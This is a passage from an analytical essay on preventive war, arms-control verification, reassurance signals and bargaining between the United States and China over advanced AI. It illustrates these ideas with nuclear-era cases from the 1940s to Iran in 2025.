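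A simplified version with the running numbers shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose state 2 sees nothing without inspections, and inspections would catch a banned programme with probability q in time for state 2 to attack. Building costs state 1 0.5. If inspectors learn nothing else, state 2 can expect 5.6 from attacking and will leave state 1 up to 4.4 in return for not building. Before subtracting the cost of building, state 1 gets 0.44 this year and 5.04 from later years if it cheats undetected, or 2.4 from the war if it is caught. Cheating is therefore worse for state 1 than accepting the full 4.4 if q is above about 0.19.

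Suppose inspections also improve state 2's odds in a war. The table assumes that state 1 receives the largest share that state 2 would accept rather than attack.

| Rise in state 2's chance of winning for each 0.1 of detection | Detection needed to stop state 1 cheating | Most detection that state 1 will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | any |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | any |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

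In the third row, a detection rate of 0.5 raises state 2's chance of winning to 0.95. State 2 could expect 7.6 from attacking, so it would leave state 1 only 2.4, the same as state 1 gets without a deal. In the last row, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Leaks make the deal harder because state 1 tolerates less inspection and state 2 has less to offer as a reward for honesty.

State 1 will refuse any inspections that raise state 2's chance of winning by more than 0.25. This limit equals the threshold at which very patient states attack to prevent a shift in power, because admitting inspectors is itself such a shift. If an attack would destroy only a tenth of the good, the limit falls to 0.11. A state that fears a limited strike, such as one on its data centres, should therefore be more reluctant to admit inspectors than one that fears a full war.

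Coe and Vaynman illustrate the trade-off with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies, which had missed much of Iraq's earlier work, mostly presumed that the programmes continued. Iraq was also strongly tempted to cheat and planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal might have been hard to reach even if Iraq had feared spying less.

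Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how weak it was, while France insisted on them as the only way to be sure that Germany was complying. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which each navy could count through espionage, without inspections. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three cases they study account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off between verifying an agreement and exposing weakness is therefore a plausible cause of many failures to reach agreement, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and do not show that it was the main cause everywhere.

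Rivals can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy through their choice of what to limit. Inspectors can check a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons at a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on assembling the weapons, they would have to visit many military bases and look for small, easily disguised work. In a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, inspectors learn little that isn't already public. A closed government has more to lose from the same visit, so equal inspection rights would burden China more than the United States.

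### Technology with civilian and military uses

Most weapons are related to a civilian technology, and this affects both sides of the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), separate two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, which depends on what it looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they can discover more when the technology is widely used.

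Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements followed this pattern.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Agreements are easiest to design (long-range ballistic missiles) | Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can accept (nuclear technology) |
| Many uses | Agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) | Agreements almost never emerge (drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons) |

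They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI there because its military and civilian uses often work in the same way and are deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear inspections and missile treaties, the two most commonly cited models for AI agreements, come from the other corners.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to recognise, instead of trying to limit AI itself. Members would set common standards, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety procedures, and enforce them on one another. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products, exclude other suppliers from profitable markets and help with the cost of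 compliance.

The proposal moves AI towards a part of the table where agreements have worked. But such a cartel would not reduce a power shift, only make it easier to see. It would also do little about a general system that is dangerous because of the research it can do, since a model that designs better batteries may also design better missiles without being labelled military.

One reply is that a project to build superintelligence would be much easier to distinguish than military AI in general, because it would need the large data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja count on as targets. If an agreement limited the size of training runs or the amount of computing power in one place, inspectors would not need to know what a system was for. Such an agreement would be like one that limits producing nuclear material rather than assembling it into weapons.

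The reply is strongest for today's largest projects. But a large data centre may also be an ordinary cloud service, so a limit on size would also restrict commercial work. And if better algorithms let a smaller data centre achieve the same result, a limit set this year would be too loose a few years later. Inspectors would then need to look inside the projects, where the companies' most valuable secrets are.

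### Reassurance by the leader

If rivals cannot agree on limits, the leading state can still try to persuade others that it will not abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this if advanced AI were about to give it a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling," the use of that advantage to threaten another country's survival.

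In the model, state 1 is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling state 2, or aggressive and gains a great deal. State 2 doesn't know which. State 1 sends a signal, and state 2 decides whether to attack at once. If it doesn't, state 1 acquires its advantage and decides whether to trample state 2. A preventive war hurts both states, but being trampled hurts state 2 more than war does.

Suppose that each side loses 1 in a preventive war, that state 2 loses 5 if state 1 tramples it, and that an aggressive state 1 would gain 3 from doing so. Without any signal, state 2 attacks if it thinks the chance that state 1 is aggressive is above 20 percent. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

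| Signal | When state 1 pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a base to protect an ally |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

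Sunk and installment costs don't make State 1's promise of restraint credible. State 1 bears them whether or not it later tramples its rival, so they don't change its incentive to do so. They don't reveal its intentions either, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and will accept any cost that a restrained one would.

Tying hands works if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 3. Even an aggressive state would then keep its word, so State 2 doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. In a variant of the model, the aggressive state also fears that if it doesn't use its advantage, its rival will catch up. If that fear outweighs the cost of a preventive war and the penalty is at least 4, an aggressive state will refuse to make the promise, which reveals that it is aggressive.

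Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to all such signals. One is that power may shift between the promise and the moment when state 1 could break it. A penalty of 3 that looks heavy today may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown tenfold, and an aggressive state's gains may have grown as well. The usual penalties might also disappear. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that no longer needs them.

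The other obstacle is that intentions change. Suppose state 2 is 90 percent sure that its rival's current leaders are restrained, which is enough to stop it attacking. But if it also sees a 15 percent chance that restrained leaders will give way to aggressive ones, or become aggressive once they have so much power, the chance of facing an aggressive state rises to 23.5 percent, and it attacks. Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy can help by giving rivals fresh evidence of what leaders want, though talk alone proves little. Political change can also help. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the book's page on New Books Network.

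A state can back a promise with a deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise. This way, the punishment doesn't depend on voters or other countries. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, which solves the problem of when to return the deposit. The proposal doesn't settle how large the deposit should be, and an aggressive state with powerful AI might take it back by force.

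Other proposed guarantees would remove the option of trampling altogether. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them, even for their own government. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. A simpler version would disable any missile that crossed into a rival's airspace, which requires detecting only the missile's location, not who started the war. An automatic penalty could also lock important assets if sensors detected an American first strike. The Iran deal set a partial precedent, since UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

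These guarantees run into four difficulties.

- Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse a request, and users often get round the refusals.
- Rivals would have to verify that no dangerous system existed anywhere, including in a secret data centre.
- A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that others could turn into weapons.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next.

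Patell and Guest note that solving the last of these problems could itself be dangerous. People may need to be able to change the goals of AI systems to prevent accidents, but a government could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

They suggest smaller near-term steps, none of which they expect to be enough alone. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a larger say over first strikes and covert action, and could limit the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design. Some of these steps could backfire. A new rule for AI-designed weapons may reassure a rival about their use, but it also gives the rival reason to expect them.

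Reassurance is more likely to work if rivals are unsure about the danger. If state 2 sees only an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, it attacks only when it puts the chance that state 1 is aggressive above 40 percent, rather than 20 percent. Modest measures may be enough to keep its estimate below 40 percent, and they might need to last only until state 2 catches up. The case for reassurance is therefore strongest before a lead looks decisive, although governments feel the least need to offer it then.

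### Payments, shared benefits and threats

State 1 could also pay its rival to stay at peace. In the running example, the most it could credibly offer fell 0.64 short of what state 2 needed. A payment of that size from outside the disputed good would prevent the war, and state 1 would be willing to pay up to 2.64. But state 2 needs to receive the payment before the shift, in a form state 1 cannot take back. Money or machinery might qualify, but a promise to share AI wealth after the technology arrives does not, for the same reason state 1's other promises fail.

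Growth from the technology can make such promises less necessary. Suppose the technology would double the yearly value of the good from next year, and an attack now would end the programme. If state 2 could still keep everything that peace saves after the shift, waiting would be worth up to 8.92 to it, compared with 5.6 from attacking. If state 1 could instead push it down to what it would get by fighting, waiting would be worth only 5.32, and state 2 would attack despite the growth. Growth therefore helps only if the weaker state can keep its share.

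Sharing the technology itself can make an agreement credible. If state 1 gives state 2 enough of it to limit the shift in power to 0.3, the effect is the same as in Chadefaux's bargain. But more governments, and perhaps more thieves, would then have a technology that can cause accidents or help terrorists. Sharing its products, such as new medicines, is less dangerous but also protects state 2 less. Patell and Guest still think such benefits could make rivals less hostile to American progress.

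A state can also make it worse for its rival to refuse an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten restrictions that would throttle China's progress, and to trade them for an agreement that binds both countries.

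Suppose China thinks it has a 30 percent chance of overtaking the United States in an open race but only a 10 percent chance under severe restrictions. An agreement that China values at 20 percent of the prize would be worse for it than the open race but better than the restricted one. The threat of restrictions could therefore lead China to accept an agreement it would otherwise reject.

The threat works only if China believes that the restrictions will follow if it refuses and will not follow if it agrees. Patell and Guest argue more generally that deterrence needs both a credible threat against a rival that does not cooperate and credible restraint towards one that does. Chip restrictions suit this because a government can ease them in stages and stop easing them if the other side cheats. But if China expected the restrictions whatever it did, they would only confirm that it was about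 to fall behind, which is when preventive attacks become attractive.

### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

The US and Chinese governments spent 2026 talking about AI while restricting each other's access to it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy, July 2026) described how Washington was using export controls to decide who could use the best American models, and how Beijing was moving towards similar controls on Chinese models. Beijing had also told Chinese users to uninstall models from Anthropic, an American company, because of security flaws that it said allowed American surveillance. Each government already suspected the other's AI of being a channel for spying or attack, which makes inspections harder to agree on.

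Later in the year, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York and agreed in principle to coordinate. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks had produced few tangible results. The two men planned to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies at their next meeting, alongside a summit in Shenzhen.

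Shortly before President Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened its chip controls. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China must now identify who is using the chips, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. American officials said export controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, said Chinese officials would bring them up anyway, since they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

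The summit on 19 November produced general statements. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

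This is at most a beginning compared with the remedies above. The governments have announced no limit on how powerful either side's AI may become, so the expected shift in power is as large as before. A rule about humans in military decisions would be very hard to monitor, because an observer would have to see inside the command systems that both sides most want to hide. Shared testing standards are more promising because they could produce evidence about models without opening military sites, but neither side has said it would let the other check the results.

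The United States refuses to trade away the restrictions that Salib wants it to offer as inducements, so China has little reason to think that concessions would bring relief. Even if this administration promised to ease the restrictions, the next one might not keep the promise. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would add further export controls to the annual defence bill and that the dispute over chips would last into the 2028 presidential election.

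Others think the talks should avoid such bargaining. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that experts exchange methods of testing and reducing risks, without binding commitments, and that the two governments keep export controls out of the discussion. This would protect the exchange from disputes over chips, but the talks would have nothing to offer a state that feared for its position. The approach therefore suits dangers that both sides already want to avoid, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

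The emergency line belongs in that category. A government that could quickly explain a malfunctioning system in a crisis would be less likely to face retaliation for something it did not intend. Neither side would have to expose its programme or give up any power. But each would still have to decide whether to believe the other, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident.

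## What states did when a rival was building nuclear weapons

The talks of 2026 are too recent to show how rivals behave when one of them is about to gain a great deal of power. Nuclear weapons provide a longer record, because since the 1940s many governments have watched a hostile state try to build a bomb. The models predict an attack when the worried state expects a large shift in power, can see what it would have to destroy, thinks an attack would work and expects to suffer little as a result. Historians can judge each of these conditions roughly, mostly from what officials wrote at the time. What officials believed matters more here than what turned out to be true.

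### How often states attack

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counted more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way, when a state has much less to lose by attacking. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, Allied bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944. Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osiraq reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times from 1984. Outside such wars, Fuhrmann found only a handful of bombings.

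Governments have considered many more attacks than they have carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1967. Indian leaders considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s and once dropped an approved plan at the last minute.

Many of these governments first looked for a partner. Israel approached Iran in 1977 about attacking Iraq's programme, India hoped to act with Israel, the Soviet Union asked the United States for help against a South African plant, and Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help against Israel's Dimona reactor. None of these approaches led to a joint attack. A partner would have shared the burden and the blame, and its refusal suggested how other countries might react.

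The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another state's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states had divergent foreign policy interests. Their estimate for violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006) on the scale of their statistical model, which doesn't translate directly into a percentage. Values from about 0.9 to 4.8 are compatible with the data, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate.

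Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. This challenges the models, in which the harm a state expects to suffer from attacking is one of the main things that hold it back. But in Fuhrmann's own case histories, India did not attack Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation, and the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because the military consequences seemed too severe.

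The two may be consistent because the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered. Governments may consider an attack because they fear a rival, then decide whether to go ahead based on their expected losses. The dataset also leaves out states that never built nuclear facilities because they expected an attack, so it may miss the cases where deterrence worked best.

Every attack Fuhrmann lists on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built or considered building nuclear weapons. He suggests that other states fear autocrats more because fewer domestic institutions restrain them. But Australia, Britain and France were American allies, which makes it hard to separate the effects of democracy and alliance. India had no such protection, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

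### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1954

The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945 and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. In June 1946 it tried to prevent this by agreement. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls later.

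Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Under any treaty, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, and the plan was never adopted. Some historians blame Baruch's terms, while others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any terms, since he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

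Some Americans wanted to use their nuclear monopoly before it ended. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking first at an enemy that seemed to threaten an air attack became widespread among American planners after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a powerful American ideal of never striking the first blow. But in August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech, and a few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks.

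There are two explanations for why this talk came to nothing. One is moral restraint, and the other is that an attack would not have worked. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The policy paper NSC 68, of April 1950, said that a first attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that bombing alone probably would not make Moscow surrender. Because both reasons weighed against attacking, it is unclear from the record before 1950 which mattered more.

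The shift was also gradual. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, well before mid-1953, the date American intelligence had considered most likely. But in June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while the Soviet Union could reach American territory only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling a weapon into a harbour.

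The United States could also respond by building a more powerful weapon. As The New York Review of Books recounts, President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Four months later he announced work on a hydrogen bomb, and in March 1950 he secretly ordered an all-out effort. This option is missing from the simplest models, in which the declining state can only accept the shift or fight.

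By 1953 the military objection to an attack was weaker, because the American arsenal had grown enormously. The years from 1952 to 1954 are therefore a better test of moral restraint. The historian Marc Trachtenberg uses archival records to argue that top American officials took seriously the idea of acting before their advantage was gone.

The best-known evidence for this is President Eisenhower's letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, on 8 September 1953, less than a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. Eisenhower wrote that the United States needed to be able to inflict greater losses on an enemy than the enemy could hope to inflict on it. If the contest went on indefinitely, he thought, the cost would drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. American leaders would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations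 required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose. His reasoning follows Powell's mechanism, in which deterrence costs more than war.

Eisenhower raised the question without answering it, and his government then looked for a cheaper form of deterrence. In October the National Security Council (1953) adopted a basic policy that recognised the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States. To meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, the policy relied more on nuclear weapons than on expensive armies. In the model, this lowers the yearly cost of deterrence and so reduces the temptation to fight. In December, shortly after proposing that nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses, Eisenhower (1953) wrote in a private memorandum that he still doubted the Soviet Union would accept strict inspection. In August 1954 he told reporters that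 preventive war had become impossible, and by the end of the year official policy ruled it out.

The United States did not attack, which fits Powell's condition, since a third world war would probably have destroyed too much for even a large shift in power to justify it. But this is a weak test, because the same model could have explained an attack by the size of the shift.

### China's programme and the approach to Moscow

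China looked like a much easier target in 1963. It had no bomb, no way to strike the United States and, as far as American intelligence knew, only a few important nuclear sites. President Kennedy also expected a large shift in power. An adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. If he was right about the shift, the models point towards an attack.

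Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to trace how the US government responded to China's nuclear weapons program. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese sites. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable.

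In April the Joint Chiefs sent a list of ways to pressure China, from propaganda and blockades to sabotage, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. He warned that unilateral action could bring retaliation and escalation, and that China might not keep to a test ban it had been forced to sign. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether pressure led to escalation or quick Chinese submission.

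Kennedy therefore looked for Soviet help. Moscow had stopped assisting China's programme, and the two communist powers were quarrelling in public. The main obstacle was an American plan for a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, including West Germany. Kennedy raised the possibility of dropping it in exchange for a wider agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected.

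In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, because whoever lacked them shouted the loudest. He was also still trying to repair relations with Beijing. In the model's terms, Khrushchev and Kennedy disagreed about the size of the shift, so they could not agree on how much risk was worth taking to stop it.

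The United States kept planning without the Soviet Union. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, offered to send commandos against the Chinese sites. Kennedy asked whether the aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland would be shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

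Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to using force. Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the documents that Burr and Richelson found show contingency plans, a joint planning group with Taiwan and repeated approaches to Soviet diplomats, so there was clearly more than talk. It is unclear from the documents what Kennedy meant by "action" when he wrote to Harriman, and he died before he had to decide whether to use force.

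The strongest case against attacking China came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could reach China, but Chinese forces couldn't reach the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and to use the bomb to deter attacks and gain prestige. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, his study accepted that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent.

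In April 1964, Johnson followed this with a study of possible attacks. He doubted the United States knew about all the targets. He thought an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably then rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. But he listed real advantages too, including giving India and perhaps Japan less reason to build a bomb.

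The running example shows why the estimate of the shift mattered so much. If a rival's chance of winning a war were about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, then for state 2, ending the rival's programme for good would be worth 2.64, and delaying it by four or five years would be worth about 1.7 to 2.1. If the chance were about to rise only to 0.35, even ending the programme for good would be worth just 0.12. Someone who expected a large shift, as Kennedy did, could therefore want to attack despite sharing Johnson's doubts about the delay, but with the small shift Johnson expected, there would be little reason to attack even if it were certain to work.

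Bundy still thought the department was understating the danger. In September 1964, after satellites had photographed a test tower, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president approved, and Bundy made one more approach to the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. President Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, so it is hard to say how much Robert Johnson's analysis influenced the decision.

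The intelligence behind the plans was poor. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A successful raid on Baotou would have left Lanzhou standing. As late as 26 August, analysts predicted no test until after the end of the year, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

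Robert Johnson's forecast was fairly accurate. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and most of Asia reacted calmly. Fears about India also had some basis, since it tested its own nuclear device in 1974.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons could make peace more stable, argued that preventive strikes on states that might already have such weapons were hard to imagine. Fuhrmann replies that governments have considered such strikes, and the Soviet Union's threat to China is the clearest case. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in March 1969, by which time China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Six years earlier,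 American officials had sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear program.

The models give a mixed prediction. The Soviet Union was far stronger, and China's forces would become harder to destroy with time, so there was a case for attacking soon. But even one surviving Chinese bomb might have destroyed a Soviet city, and a conventional war with China could have lasted for years. The United States made it known that it would not welcome an attack. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. Chinese leaders dispersed from the capital in case the offer of talks was a trick.

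Some historians think Moscow was bluffing to force China to negotiate, and others think parts of the Soviet leadership were serious about attacking. Either way, the threat had to frighten China enough to make it negotiate, and it gave China a strong reason to protect its forces better. The outcome is closer to Schelling's contests in risk-taking than to Powell's preventive war, because China's small arsenal already made a full attack very dangerous.

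### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor, which most observers saw as the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel faced the conditions in which an attack is most tempting. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, Israel had to destroy only one site, and Iraq's war with Iran limited its ability to retaliate. Iraq had also fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

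Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, supplied by France and inspected by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many governments therefore condemned the attack. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Israel would have suffered another Holocaust. By the formula for sabotage, a leader who believes this will act on quite weak evidence. If the benefit of stopping a real bid were 50 times the harm from acting, and the raid had an 80 percent chance of working, Begin would have acted if he thought there was more than a 2.5 percent chance that the threat was real.

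The raid destroyed the reactor, but how long it delayed Iraq is disputed. Iraq then secretly pursued a larger programme based on enriching uranium, and American bombers missed parts of it in 1991 because they didn't know about them. Critics of the raid say it made Saddam Hussein more determined. Defenders answer that without it he might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both may be right, since a strike can delay a programme and also lead a state to hide it.

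In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote later that the mission would have been easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor on its own in September, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few leaders condemned the attack.

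Israel and the United States saw the same target and agreed that an attack would work. But stopping the programme mattered much more to Israel, as Syria's neighbour, and the two allies disagreed about how much diplomatic harm an attack would do. Israel limited that harm by saying nothing publicly, which put the Syrian government under less pressure to respond. It is impossible to know whether Syria would have tried again, because a civil war began there in 2011.

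### North Korea in 1994

North Korea showed that attacking a weak state can be very dangerous even if it has no nuclear weapons. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found irregularities in North Korea's account of its plutonium. When the agency asked for special inspections in early 1993, the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plants at Yongbyon were visible and within reach of American aircraft. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American planners expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties within three months.

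In the model, such a war destroys so much that state 2 should prefer almost any bargain. The US defence secretary, William Perry, later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter led to talks, and in October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

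The agreement limited the shift in power and was easy to check, since inspectors could see whether the plants at Yongbyon were running. It broke down because neither side fully trusted the other's later promises. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which is much easier to hide. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The bargain delayed the shift but did not prevent it, as the models predict when a state keeps the ability to start again.

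### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. It found no such weapons, and American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Debs and Monteiro use the case to illustrate their model of hidden investment, in which a state may attack on suspicion alone.

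The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly fits this explanation. Iraq had hidden weapons work before 1991, American officials expected a quick victory, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made them less willing to live with uncertainty. The comparison with North Korea also fits. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 while preparing to make more plutonium, so its programme was much further along than Iraq's. The United States chose diplomacy there, where war would have been far more destructive.

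The timing of the 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the model badly. In the model, better information should lower suspicion and make an attack less likely. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead within two weeks. Either American leaders didn't trust the inspectors, or the nuclear programme wasn't their main reason for war. Many scholars think that leaders also wanted to replace the Iraqi government, demonstrate American power or reshape the region. If so, Iraq is weaker evidence about preventive war over nuclear weapons than the official justification for the war suggests.

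### Iran, from the agreement of 2015 to the war of 2026

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann, writing in the early 2010s, listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, from the enrichment plants at Natanz and Qom to a reactor in Tehran. Iran could also retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Israeli leaders and the king of Saudi Arabia called for an attack. The models suggest that a state should look for a bargain when an attack would bring heavy losses and might delay the rival's program only briefly.

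In 2015 Iran and six major powers reached a nuclear agreement. Iran limited its enrichment, gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted continuous monitoring. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The agreement was a bargain over power of the kind that Chadefaux describes, and it made the programme more visible. Its weakness was that some of the main limits expired after 10 to 15 years, and critics objected that this only postponed the shift in power.

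The agreement failed much sooner, for a reason Powell's basic model leaves out. In that model, the rising state is the one with a motive to break its promise. But President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. One American administration could not bind the next to its promise. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons.

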